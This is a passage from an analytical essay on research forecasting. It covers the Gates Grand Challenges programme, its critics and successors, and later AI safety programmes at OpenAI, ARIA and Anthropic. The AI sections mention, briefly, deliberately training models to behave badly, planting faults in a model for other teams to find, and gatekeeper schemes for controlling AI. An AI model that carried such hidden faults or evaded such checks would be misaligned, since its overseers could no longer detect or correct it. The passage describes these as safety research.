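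The data behind the averages may not suit the programme either. *Non-commercial pharmaceutical R&D* assumes that the vast majority of the data come from commercial research, because charities and universities have only recently begun to take products through late trials. A company will drop a safe and effective drug that won't make money, so commercial failure rates could overstate the scientific risk. But it is also harder to find someone to pay for phase 3 when a product has no commercial market, as Robert Sievers discovered with his inhaled measles vaccine.

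The European Vaccine Initiative, a non-profit, applied the model to its own 18 vaccine candidates. *Pipeline analysis of a vaccine candidate portfolio for diseases of poverty* reports 0.69 expected launches between 2019 and 2031. The expected number rose significantly when the initiative replaced the model's assumptions with figures from its own experience. Those figures may well suit its vaccines better than figures from a general database. But there is also a psychological reason to be wary when an organisation's own figures are more optimistic than the average.

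### The planning fallacy

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) used the term "planning fallacy" for the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, even after similar projects have run late. They attributed this to what they called an internal approach to prediction, in which people think through the steps of their own plan and ignore how long comparable plans took.

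Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of a building that will be finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or spells of bad weather. Each problem is unlikely, but there are many of them. If a plan depends on ten independent things and each has a 90 percent chance of going well, the chance that they all do is only 35 percent. People tend not to grasp this intuitively. Adding some extra time rarely solves the problem, according to Kahneman and Tversky, because the new estimate stays too close to the old one.

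They recommended an external approach, which begins by asking how long such projects usually last. This became known as reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes three steps. The forecaster first finds a group of past projects, large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new project for a fair comparison. The forecaster then finds out how those projects' results were distributed, and finally places the new project within that distribution.

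Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they needed 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He realised that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

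The expert knew the relevant facts when he made his first estimate, but had not thought to use them. The medical researchers on the programme's board seem to have made the same mistake when they left time out of their questions. The grant teams' detailed planning may have made this mistake more likely. Kahneman and Tversky warned that knowing a particular case closely makes it seem unique and hides the relevance of other cases.

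The founders could reply that their projects were unique. Nobody had ever made a gene drive, for example, so there was no average time for making one. Kahneman and Tversky accept that some predictions, such as the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, have almost no useful precedents. Flyvbjerg also concedes that a reference class is harder to find for new technologies.

This is a good defence of the scientific part of the forecasts, but it works much less well for the rest, because a completely new vaccine has to go through the same trials and approval as any other. Kahneman and Tversky also suggested getting around the problem by comparing overruns instead of absolute times. Projects in different technologies may have little else in common, but their planners tend to make similar mistakes. The curriculum took between three and five times as long as the team had estimated. Gates tripled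 his own estimate in 2010. Two cases are too few to establish a typical overrun, but a funder with records of a few dozen old grants could calculate one quite easily.

Flyvbjerg found a similar pattern in transport projects. Rail projects cost 45 percent more than forecast on average, and forecasts had not improved in 70 years. He argued that if bad data caused the errors, forecasts would be too high as well as too low, and the errors would shrink as methods improved. He attributed the persistent bias to honest optimism and to what he called strategic misrepresentation, in which planners deliberately make a project look better to win approval. Gates had little reason to mislead, since the money was his own foundation's. The applicants had more reason to promise quick results, because they were competing for grants of up to $20 million.

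### The optimiser's curse

Choosing from a large pool creates a different bias, which can arise even when nobody is too optimistic. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed. That option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate happens to be too high.

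*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes an example with three options that are all worth zero. If the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three estimates will be too high by about 0.85 on average. With 30 options, it will be too high by around 2.

The expected disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value, though larger than Smith and Winkler first reported. In 2007 they corrected a mistake in their simulation, which raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart.

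The same reasoning applies to research grants. Suppose that a proposal's score is its true quality plus a random error, and that both follow a bell curve. On average, the share of a proposal's apparent advantage that is real equals

variance of true quality ÷ (variance of true quality + variance of errors).

If errors in the scores vary as much as true quality, a proposal that scores ten points above the average is, on average, only five points better than the average. If the variance of the errors is three times that of true quality, only a quarter of the advantage is real.

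The programme funded about 3 percent of its applicants. Suppose, for illustration, that it took the top 3 percent by score and that scoring errors varied as much as true quality. The winners would then appear about 3.2 standard deviations of true quality better than the average applicant, but would really be about 1.6 better. A typical winner would be ahead of roughly 95 percent of applicants. The competition would therefore have been well worth holding, but the foundation would have been wrong to expect as much from the winners as their scores suggested.

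The real errors may have been larger or smaller. Several rounds of judging should have corrected some lucky scores, but the board's earlier choice of challenges had its own errors. The record doesn't show whether the panels gave higher marks to proposals that promised faster results. If they did, they would also have tended to select the teams with the least realistic schedules.

Smith and Winkler proposed that decision-makers use Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with prior knowledge about how good such options usually are, and only then choose. This pulls high estimates down towards the average, the most uncertain ones furthest. When all the estimates are equally uncertain, the ranking usually stays the same and only the expectations change. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on what the decision-maker wants to achieve, and that nobody has yet worked out an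 optimal method for many cases.

A research funder would have found it hard to choose which past success rate to start from. In 2003 it could have used Struck's 22 percent or the 5 percent from the study of 101 promising findings, which lead to very different expectations. Either would have been better than taking the scores at face value. Smith and Winkler had not yet named the curse, but Kahneman and Tversky had explained the main idea in 1977. Their example was an editor who likes a novel better than 95 percent of similar books and so predicts that its sales will be in the top 5 percent. Since sales are hard to predict, the sensible forecast lies somewhere between that and the average.

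### Other targeted programmes, late and on time

The planning fallacy and the optimiser's curse can affect any funder, and many programmes had run late before this one. In May 2003 Dickson compared it with the "war on cancer", which President Richard Nixon began in December 1971 by signing a generous research funding law. Supporters had reasoned that a country that could put a man on the moon could surely defeat cancer. Dickson wrote that the war had still not been won after more than thirty years and almost $50 billion. He thought the Gates programme's ambitions were more realistic.

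His verdict on cancer now looks a little harsh. The US death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since its peak in 1991, although much of the decline came from people quitting smoking. Judah Folkman's 1971 proposal to treat tumours by attacking their blood supply also led to a therapy for people, though according to Science-Based Medicine this took about thirty years.

Another famous prediction came in April 1984, when the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. American researchers began testing one in people in 1987, only about a year late. People often remember her prediction as a promise of a finished vaccine, which makes it sound worse than it was. But the early candidates failed, and more than forty years after her announcement there is still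 no licensed HIV vaccine.

The predictions about cancer and AIDS are well known partly because they were wrong, so a fair comparison also needs programmes that kept to their schedules. The Human Genome Project started in 1990 with a plan to read all human DNA in 15 years. It finished in April 2003, two years early, just as the Gates programme was getting under way. Its goal was a sequence, which needed no clinical trials or manufacturer. Treatments based on the sequence took much longer, and Dickson was already writing about disappointment with genomics in May 2003.

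The Gates Foundation had its own success with a vaccine against meningitis A, which regularly caused epidemics across a broad belt of Africa. In 2001 it gave a ten-year grant to develop an affordable vaccine, and mass vaccination began in Burkina Faso in December 2010, the same month that Gates told *The New York Times* he had been naïve about Grand Challenges. The project used an established method, in which manufacturers attach sugars from the bacterium's coat to a protein. It also had a manufacturer and a target price that African governments could afford. It took about ten years, close to what Struck's average would have suggested.

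Covid vaccines are the best evidence against relying too heavily on reference classes. *Probability of Success and Timelines for the Development of Vaccines*, from SPS, a pharmacy service of Britain's National Health Service, summarises a study of earlier vaccines against emerging viral diseases. Only 10 percent had gone from phase 2 to a licence within ten years, and a Covid vaccine within 18 months would be unprecedented outside influenza. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* discussed how development could be shortened from the usual 17 years to 17 months. British and American regulators authorised the first vaccines for emergency use in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

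A forecast based only on past vaccines would have badly overestimated how long Covid-19 vaccines would take. Much of the research was older than the pandemic, including years of work on messenger RNA and on related coronaviruses. Governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, companies ran trial phases at the same time, and the virus was so common that large trials produced results quickly. A careful forecaster in 2020 could have seen that many of the usual causes of delay were missing. In 2003 the Gates programme had no emergency, no factories waiting and few guaranteed buyers, so there was little reason to expect its vaccines to take less than the usual ten years.

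## Was the programme worth its cost, and did its redesign help?

A research programme that runs late can still be worth its cost if its results are valuable enough and would not have appeared without it. Critics doubted that Grand Challenges would meet either condition even before it made its first grants.

### Technology, poverty and existing remedies

The strongest criticism of the programme came from Anne-Emanuelle Birn of the University of Toronto, writing in *The Lancet* in March 2005, three months before the foundation announced the winners. She argued that the board had treated ill health as a technical matter, separate from the poverty and politics behind much of it. Experts already believed that existing measures could prevent two-thirds of child deaths, so a lack of inventions could not be the main problem.

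Birn's evidence came from Uruguay's history. From 1905 the government tried almost every kind of health measure, yet infant mortality barely changed for nearly four decades. It began to fall steeply only after 1943, when the government introduced family allowances. One country's experience is weak evidence, especially as antibiotics also arrived in the 1940s. Birn accepted that researchers can hardly separate the effects of medicine, income and politics on the fall in death rates after the Second World War.

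Her objections to particular challenges have held up better. She agreed that vaccines needing no refrigerator could reach more people in places without electricity. But electricity would also keep food fresh and let people study after dark, so she asked why the foundation did not support electrification too. Nine years later, the foundation's own analysts found that buying more refrigerators was the cheaper option. She also warned against putting every nutrient into one staple crop, and disease has since forced the foundation to rethink its work on bananas. Her argument that vaccines against diarrhoea would make clean water seem less urgent was her weakest, because a child who avoids rotavirus is better off whatever the government does about water.

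David McCoy, a public health expert at Queen Mary University in London, made a related criticism in 2014. He told HeraldNet that the main harm was "in the opportunity cost", because funders kept looking for new solutions instead of removing the barriers to existing ones. He said that stronger health systems would reduce many diseases, but that heavy promotion of schemes like Grand Challenges drew attention away from building them.

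A project in Uganda gives an idea of what McCoy had in mind. *A grander challenge* (Pariyo, Serwadda and colleagues, 2011) described a pilot that gave pregnant women vouchers for motorcycle taxis and paid clinics extra for each safe delivery, for about $10 per birth in total. Deliveries in clinics roughly tripled compared with a similar area, but the team had not yet measured whether fewer mothers or babies died. At that price, $450 million would pay for 45 million deliveries. Pilots often cost more when governments expand them, and someone would have to pay again for the next 45 million, whereas a new vaccine can go on saving lives for decades. But the voucher scheme increased clinic deliveries within three months, while most attempts to make a new vaccine fail.

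### Replies to the critics

The Gates Foundation was not ignoring delivery, since it paid for the Ugandan pilot and helped to pay for existing vaccines through Gavi. The original grants came to about $90 million a year for five years. That is roughly 3 percent of the $3 billion or more that the foundation spent in 2014, though a larger share of its smaller budget in 2005.

This answers the complaint about money well, but not the one about attention, since a small programme can get a lot of publicity. But nobody seems to have measured how much attention the programme diverted, or shown that governments would have spent more on clinics without it.

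Gates defended the programme by saying that few leading scientists worked on global health when it began, and that it had drawn many in. This is plausible, given how little research money went to the diseases of poor countries. But other funding for global health was growing quickly in those years, so some of the scientists would probably have entered the field anyway.

New tools can also make delivery easier. Scott O'Neill's *Wolbachia* mosquitoes protect people who never visit a clinic, and poverty doesn't have to fall first. They are the best reply to Birn, who thought technical fixes would fail in these conditions.

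Even so, the programme has probably not yet saved enough lives to justify its cost. By the foundation's figures, severe dengue killed about 12,500 people a year, and roughly four billion people live in places where they could catch the disease. If those deaths were spread evenly, about 16 a year would occur among the five million people reached by trial releases. O'Neill's team chose places with more dengue than average, but preventing even ten times as many deaths would be a small return on $450 million. The mosquitoes also prevent a great deal of illness, and wider releases could save many more lives. The financial case for the programme therefore depends mainly on future benefits and on how much credit it deserves for knowledge that other people have used.

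### What an evaluation would need

In 2014 Harold Varmus asked whether the programme had succeeded, and there is still no good answer. No independent evaluation of the original 44 projects appears to have been published since. Lalli and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Saving Lives at Birth* that evidence of the effectiveness of Grand Challenges programmes in general was lacking.

The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened without the funding. The best available method is to compare the winners with applicants who narrowly missed out on a grant. If reviewers ranked two proposals almost equally and funded only one, later differences between the teams are probably due to the money. In *How We Review Grand Challenges Proposals*, the Gates Foundation says that it typically funds between a quarter and a half of full proposals, and that it is certain to turn down good ones at every stage.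 This makes its rejected applicants a promising comparison group.

The original programme had more than 350 unsuccessful full proposals, but its 44 projects are too few for a precise answer. Suppose a fifth of the winners reached development, as the foundation reported in 2014, and a tenth of the near-misses would have done so. With 44 teams in each group, a study would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. An 80 percent chance would require about 200 teams in each group. Explorations has made enough grants for a study of that size, if the foundation kept the reviewers' scores and lets outsiders use them.

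A near-miss study would also have to follow the teams for a long time, since after five years there would be papers and prototypes to count but hardly any products. It would not settle the dispute with Birn and McCoy, because a grant can greatly help a team and still save fewer lives than the same money spent on clinics. Settling that dispute requires a separate comparison of lives saved per dollar.

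### The survey of declined applicants

The foundation has made one modest attempt to find out what its calls achieve beyond the projects it funds. Buchsbaum reported in 2014 that the foundation had surveyed rejected applicants to Explorations. Of those who replied, 43 percent said they had come up with their idea in response to the call, and 8 percent had found money for the work elsewhere. He concluded that the calls indirectly increased funding for new ideas.

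The possible effect is large because Explorations turned down about 97 percent of applications, or 970 out of every 1,000. If the replies were typical, about 78 of those 970 found other funding, more than twice as many as the 30 that the foundation supported itself. But only ideas that the calls prompted count towards the calls' effect. If new and old ideas were equally likely to find other money, the calls prompted about 33 of the 78.

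The survey is weak evidence even for this smaller number. Buchsbaum did not say how many people were surveyed or what share replied, and applicants who hope to try again have a reason to tell a funder that it inspired them. A new idea is also not necessarily a good one, and time spent on it is taken from other work.

The 8 percent figure also suggests that most of the declined work had found no other funder by the time of the survey, so Explorations grants may pay for research that would otherwise not happen. But winning proposals should be better on average than declined ones, so a larger share of the winners could probably have found other money. Estimating how many would require comparing them with proposals that narrowly missed funding.

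In 2018 Buchsbaum mentioned a survey of nearly 4,000 applicants in which many said the calls had inspired them to innovate in new ways, but he gave no percentages.

### Small first grants and more attention to delivery

Explorations began in May 2008, about two years before the original grants were due to end, so the foundation changed its approach before it knew how most of the first projects would turn out. Wong (2012), in *4 Years of Grand Challenges Explorations = Innovative Ideas That Keep on Giving*, explained that the scheme filled a gap in seed funding for high-risk ideas.

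By 2010 the foundation's leaders were openly critical of their early methods. Tachi Yamada, who directed its global health work, said, "We were giving away money as fast as we could" (Mungcal, 2010, *Gates Foundation Changes Strategy for Global Health Research*). Buchsbaum added that the large commitments had made it hard to change course or take up new approaches. The median original grant of $8.8 million would have paid for 88 first grants of $100,000. The foundation could then give more money to the few projects that looked promising and stop funding the rest.

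This makes failure much cheaper but does little to shorten development. Researchers can use a small grant to find out quickly that an idea does not work, but a successful idea still needs the same trials, licences and factories as before. Staged funding may add delay, because teams have to win more money between stages. In 2014, six years after the launch, HeraldNet reported that no Explorations project had yet succeeded. That was too early to judge new vaccines or drugs, but some of the projects were much simpler.

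The foundation also began to ask for help with delivery. One call, organised with the WHO and the health non-profit PATH, was for better ways to run immunisation systems. By 2014 many calls did not require new technology, including one for ways to get drugs to people with parasitic infections.

The foundation could still repeat its old mistake of developing a technology before planning how to deliver it. Researchers installed several high-tech toilets it had funded, costing about $8,000 each, in the Indian city of Raichur, but residents refused to use them. The foundation's plan for delivery, which came after the prototypes, was to lower the price through mass production and have private companies service the toilets for a small fee.

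The third change was to support more scientists in the affected countries, but progress was slow. *Herding mosquitos, peanut butter antibiotics, and LEDs that guess your age* (Buchsbaum and Neal, 2015) reported that one round of Explorations drew more than 1,800 applications from 109 countries, but the 52 winners came from only 19. The foundation later committed an initial $50 million to a ten-year scheme that prioritises scientists in low- and middle-income countries, according to Devex's *Will the Gates Foundation $50M grant democratize R&D?*.

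Saving Lives at Birth had a similar imbalance. USAID, then the US government's aid agency, started it in 2011 with the Gates Foundation and other funders to prevent deaths of mothers and newborns. The programme accepted ideas of any kind from anywhere, but 83 percent of its awards went to organisations based in rich countries. Finnegan, Biru and colleagues interviewed 40 people, including health officials, funders and grant winners, for *Improving global maternal and newborn survival via innovation* (2021). Many thought that applicants from rich countries were simply better at writing grant proposals in English.

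About two-thirds of the experts asked would have preferred targeted calls to open ones. They agreed with the original board that problems should be named in advance, but wanted priorities set jointly with the countries concerned.

### Results in Canada and at USAID

Canada and USAID copied the Gates model, and outside evaluators have examined their versions more thoroughly than anyone has examined the original. The table compares them. Saving Lives at Birth was one of USAID's nine programmes, so the row above it includes its results.

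| Programme | Money | Projects or awards | Reported results | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gates programme | More than $450 million | 44 projects | One in partial use after more than 20 years | No independent evaluation |
| Canada's fund | 225 million Canadian dollars pledged | 346 innovations developed by 2014 | About 8,700 lives saved within five years | Poor monitoring |
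| Nine USAID programmes | $463 million | 767 awards | Five rated as meeting their targets; very few innovations at scale | Too little data to judge cost-effectiveness |
| Saving Lives at Birth | $77 million in direct support | 147 awards | More than 11,500 lives saved | Mostly early-stage projects; nearly half of grant winners did not answer the survey |

The Canadian government set up its fund in 2008, and a new non-profit, Grand Challenges Canada, ran it. Adams, Guimaraes and colleagues (2015), in *Development Innovation Fund*, estimated that the fund had saved 8,689 lives, with a range of 209 to 16,415. Dividing the whole pledge by these figures gives a cost per life of about 26,000 Canadian dollars at the central estimate, 14,000 at the top of the range and more than a million at the bottom. The calculation leaves out later benefits and health improvements among the many people not counted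 as lives saved.

Adams and colleagues concluded that the fund was good value for money, which is hard to reconcile with such a wide range. They blamed the imprecision on Grand Challenges Canada's weak monitoring, and warned that its way of reporting results damaged the credibility of its real achievements. They also found that an unusually high share of small projects expanded successfully, which made them suspect that the fund was taking too few risks with its larger grants.

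Rajiv Shah, who ran USAID and had earlier worked at the Gates Foundation, told HeraldNet that his agency had designed its version "to have impact quickly, at scale". The consultancy Triple Line tested this claim in a review of nine programmes for USAID in 2020 and 2021. It rated five as having met or exceeded their targets, but one, on clean energy for farms, had never set clear numerical targets. Three others could not be rated because their aims were too vague. The last, on government accountability, performed badly and closed six months early.

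Triple Line found that very few innovations had reached scale. It advised USAID to use Grand Challenges to prepare innovations for wide use, and to pay for the expansion in other ways. Only 20 of the 519 awards with known amounts were for $2 million or more, and even $2 million is rarely enough to take a health product through late trials and into production.

USAID's most impressive early result involved chlorhexidine, an old and common antiseptic that health workers in Nepal began putting on newborns' umbilical cords to prevent infection. JSI, which supported the national roll-out, estimated that the treatment had reached 2.1 million babies and saved 9,600 lives by November 2017. Valente, Sievertsen and Puri (2020), in *Saving Neonatal Lives for a Quarter*, found that it cut newborn deaths by 56 percent among babies likely to be born at home, but had no effect among those likely to be born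 in a health facility.

The benefit does not carry over everywhere. A trial in Zambia, where more women give birth in clinics, found no reduction in deaths, according to Boston University's *Umbilical Cord Antiseptic Not Effective in Reducing Infant Deaths in Africa* (2016). GiveWell's *Chlorhexidine for Umbilical Cord Care* puts the average reduction across five trials at 15 percent. JSI's estimate for Nepal is still plausible, because it amounts to one death prevented for about every 220 babies treated. But this success came from delivering an existing remedy, which is what McCoy had asked for, so it is little evidence of whether USAID's design could speed up the invention of new ones.

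The Odón device is a better test of that. In 2006 Jorge Odón, an Argentine car mechanic, had the idea for a fairly simple device that helps with difficult births by placing an inflatable cuff around the baby's head. In 2014 HeraldNet reported that production of the USAID-backed device should start soon. It won European approval only in spring 2025, almost two decades after Odón had the idea, and doctors had used it in just over 300 births by its official launch in May 2026, according to North Bristol NHS Trust's *Southmead maternity team celebrates historic milestone as 300th baby delivered*. Those births were in Europe, not in the poor countries that USAID wanted to help.

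USAID also helped spread the original programme's main success. Its programme against the Zika virus, which *Aedes aegypti* also carries, supported O'Neill's organisation, by then called the World Mosquito Program. A pilot in Colombia covering about 40,000 people grew into a project in two cities with 2.5 million inhabitants. Someone from the organisation told Triple Line that it probably wouldn't have scaled up without USAID's money. Funding under the original design produced the method, and funding under the later one helped expand it, so the two designs complemented each other.

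Duke Global Health Innovation Center's *Evaluating Saving Lives at Birth* (2020) offers some evidence that the newer design speeds up development. Teams moved through the stages of development faster while they had a grant than before or afterwards. But teams probably apply when they are ready to move ahead, so some would have sped up anyway. According to the center's *Evaluating SL@B Final Report 2020* (2020), its researchers could not compare winners with applicants who narrowly missed out, because the funders had asked them not to review the selection process. Only 28 percent of survey respondents were operating in at least one market.

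The researchers also warned that the name "Saving Lives at Birth" might create unrealistic expectations, since early-stage projects were unlikely to reduce deaths within three to five years. They recommended that the funders publish target success rates and timelines. The redesign had reduced the cost of each failure and brought in delivery sooner, but nine years after the launch the funders still had not agreed on a forecast of how long success should take.

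### Would an accurate forecast have deterred the funders?

Overoptimism may have helped the programme. In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people often start worthwhile projects only because they underestimate the difficulties. One of his examples was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. Its planners had relied on local bamboo, which flowered and died soon after the mill opened, and the managers then found other supplies. If the planners had foreseen the problem, they might never have built the mill. Hirschman thought people also underestimate their ability to solve problems, so the two errors tend to cancel out. He called this the "hiding hand", because it conceals the difficulties until people are committed.

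O'Neill's project fits this description well. His plan to shorten mosquitoes' lives failed in the field, but by then his team had found a strain that blocked the virus. The heat-stable vaccines are a counterexample, because they were harder to bring to market and less useful on their own than the foundation had expected.

Bent Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied to Hirschman in 2016 that cases like the vaccines are typical. Planners who underestimate costs usually overestimate benefits as well, a pattern they called the "malevolent hiding hand". Hirschman had studied 11 projects, but in a sample of about 2,000, only around a fifth had unexpected benefits large enough to outweigh their unexpected costs.

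This reply is strong for dams and railways but weaker for research. A railway never carries a hundred times the passengers its planners forecast, but a single medical discovery can be worth more than all the failures around it. It may therefore be acceptable for four in five research projects to disappoint, and Gates had expected about that many to fail.

Gates funded the programme believing that most of it would fail, which is a reason to doubt that he needed to be misled. His foundation had also given a ten-year grant for the meningitis vaccine in 2001, so a long schedule did not deter it. He kept supporting risky research after he corrected his forecast in 2010, though by then his reputation was tied to it. Governments might be easier to deter, since politicians like to see results before the next election.

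An accurate forecast would more likely have changed how the foundation spent the money. If the foundation had expected products to take 15 years, it would have had good reason to fund fewer teams and save some of the budget for later trials. Robert Sievers needed at least $3 million, less than 1 percent of the programme's funding, to test his inhaled measles vaccine in children.

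## What have directed AI safety programmes promised, and what have they delivered?

The AI safety programmes that have published a technical goal and a date are much younger than Grand Challenges, and some of their most important deadlines have not yet passed. Five have enough of a record to compare forecasts with results. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team early, Britain's Safeguarded AI programme and Anthropic's interpretability work are still running, and two US government programmes have finished.

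### Superalignment at OpenAI

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and superintelligence means AI much smarter than humans. The team's goal, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027.

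Existing methods relied on people judging an AI system's behaviour, which people would not be able to do reliably once the system was much smarter than they were. The team therefore planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human and have it do much of the remaining work. To see whether their methods could detect bad behaviour, the researchers would deliberately train some models to behave badly.

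The plan was more specific than anything the founders of Grand Challenges had said in public. It had a target date and defined success as evidence that would convince researchers in machine learning and AI safety, but it had no dated milestones along the way. OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not guarantee success.

OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, called this the largest investment in alignment ever made, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He thought it was probably more than everyone had spent on alignment before.

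The team lasted ten months. Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and OpenAI moved the remaining 25 or so members to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. Kahn's half-dozen sources said that managers had routinely refused the team's requests for more computing power. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name.

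The promise was also too vague to check. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. At 5 percent a year, OpenAI would have owed the team only about 4 percent by the time the team closed, so receiving much less than 20 percent does not prove that OpenAI had broken its promise by then. The refused requests are better evidence that the company was not treating the work as a priority.

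Superalignment lost its institutional support, so it is poor evidence about whether four years was long enough for the science. In December 2023 the team published a paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, a useful stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. But one source said that the shortage of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, so nobody knows how far it would have got otherwise.

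OpenAI's leaders may have withheld support partly because they doubted the research. After the team closed, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman described an approach that emphasised testing current models over theories about future ones. But Kahn did not report anyone blaming a scientific failure. Most of his sources said the shortages got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, which left the team without its most influential advocate. One source said the shortages had begun before the dispute.

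The Grand Challenges teams, by contrast, mostly had the money they were promised and still took longer than Gates expected.

### Safeguarded AI in Britain

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. It began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, wanted AI systems to come with the kind of safety guarantees engineers give for bridges or aircraft.

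AI companies usually test a model by asking it many questions or having skilled users try to provoke bad behaviour. These tests can reveal problems but cannot show that none remain. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only after a proof that the chance of an unsafe outcome stayed below an agreed limit under every plausible starting condition.

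Suppose engineers want an AI controller to balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. Other AI systems would first help them write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise definition of harm, and people would audit both. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the controller must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. AI would then train the controller and search for a proof that it met this limit.

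Finding such a proof might take a very capable AI that nobody fully trusts, but a much simpler program can check it. The operators would use the controller only if the proof passed. The weak point is the model of the grid, because a valid proof about an inaccurate model guarantees little about the real grid, so Dalrymple wanted people to audit the model.

Dalrymple aimed to have a convincing demonstration by the end of the programme in at least one narrow area, such as electricity grids, supply chains or clinical trials. The AI system would have to be more effective and more robust than existing operations, and its full use in that area would have to be worth billions of pounds.

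He also hoped that success would persuade scientists around the world that this was a workable route to safe AI. Rival countries and companies might then agree to use very powerful AI only inside such systems. In his simplified model, their willingness to cooperate depended on how long the restriction would last and how much they would earn in the meantime. He aimed for a restriction of less than 15 years, with earnings of more than 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI.

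ARIA dropped a large part of this plan in November 2025. It had intended to give a single non-profit £18 million to develop the machine learning the gatekeeper needed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose AI would soon provide many of the abilities the non-profit was supposed to develop, and that ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants. A colleague suggested stopping the competition straight away, and he and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

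ARIA made a second change in 2026, cancelling a planned funding call for physical systems such as grids and making cybersecurity the main application instead. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became its technical adviser.

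Ammann published a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. The table compares her thesis with the original.

| | Dalrymple's thesis, 2024 | Ammann's thesis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Show that a gatekeeper can make powerful AI safe to use | Use AI to model and verify critical software and physical systems |
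| Machine learning | £18 million for specialised work | General-purpose models; the £18 million goes to tools for writing and checking proofs |
| First applications | Physical systems and operations, such as grids and supply chains | Cybersecurity, with physical systems later |
| Economic value of an application | Billions of pounds in total | Hundreds of millions of pounds a year |
| International aim | Agreement to use powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper | Evidence that changes what experts think is achievable |
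| Results due by the end | A working demonstration in at least one area | An open-source toolkit and demonstrations on important systems |

The economic targets are closer than they look, because an application that saved £200 million a year indefinitely would be worth £4 billion today at a discount rate of 5 percent.

The change of application matters more. In an earlier US military programme, software with mathematical proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks, including attacks on a crewed helicopter. Because researchers already know that the basic method can work, cybersecurity gives Safeguarded AI a better chance of a success by 2027. But a secure firewall, which was Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025, would be weak evidence that anyone could certify an AI system running a power grid.

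ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme lists 22 theory projects, which are meant to lead to a common mathematical language for models, safety requirements and proofs. One applications team has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled how those chains work. The toolkit is still in development. ARIA was accepting applications for cybersecurity projects until 1 July 2026, so the winners will have less than 18 months before the programme ends.

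Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after that. This is reasonable for a toolkit, but it means that most of the hoped-for benefit would come after the programme is judged. The Gates Foundation similarly began describing Grand Challenges as part of a process lasting generations.

AI progressed faster than Dalrymple had forecast. This saved his programme £18 million, because AI companies were developing the necessary abilities anyway, but it also left less time to build safeguards before those companies released more powerful systems. ARIA at least responded quickly, whereas the Gates Foundation had found it hard to change its plans after committing most of its money in large five-year grants.

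### Interpretability at Anthropic

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that its developers did not set by hand. Its neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to a mix of unrelated concepts. Researchers can partly separate these concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break the model's internal activity down into "features", each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which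 case the company had found at most 3 percent of them.

Researchers can also trace how features affect one another. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a Claude model first activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. In a more practical test, one Anthropic team planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools.

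In the same essay, Amodei also said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, much as doctors use an MRI scan. This standard sounds like the one he set for 2027, so the 2027 goal is probably better read as an ambition than as his best guess. He worried that even this might be too late, because extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

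It will be hard to judge whether the 2027 goal has been met. "By 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of the year, and Amodei did not define "reliably" or "most". Checking whether a tool finds most of a model's problems also requires knowing how many there are. Researchers can plant a known number of problems in a model and test the tool on those, but the model's natural problems may be harder to find.

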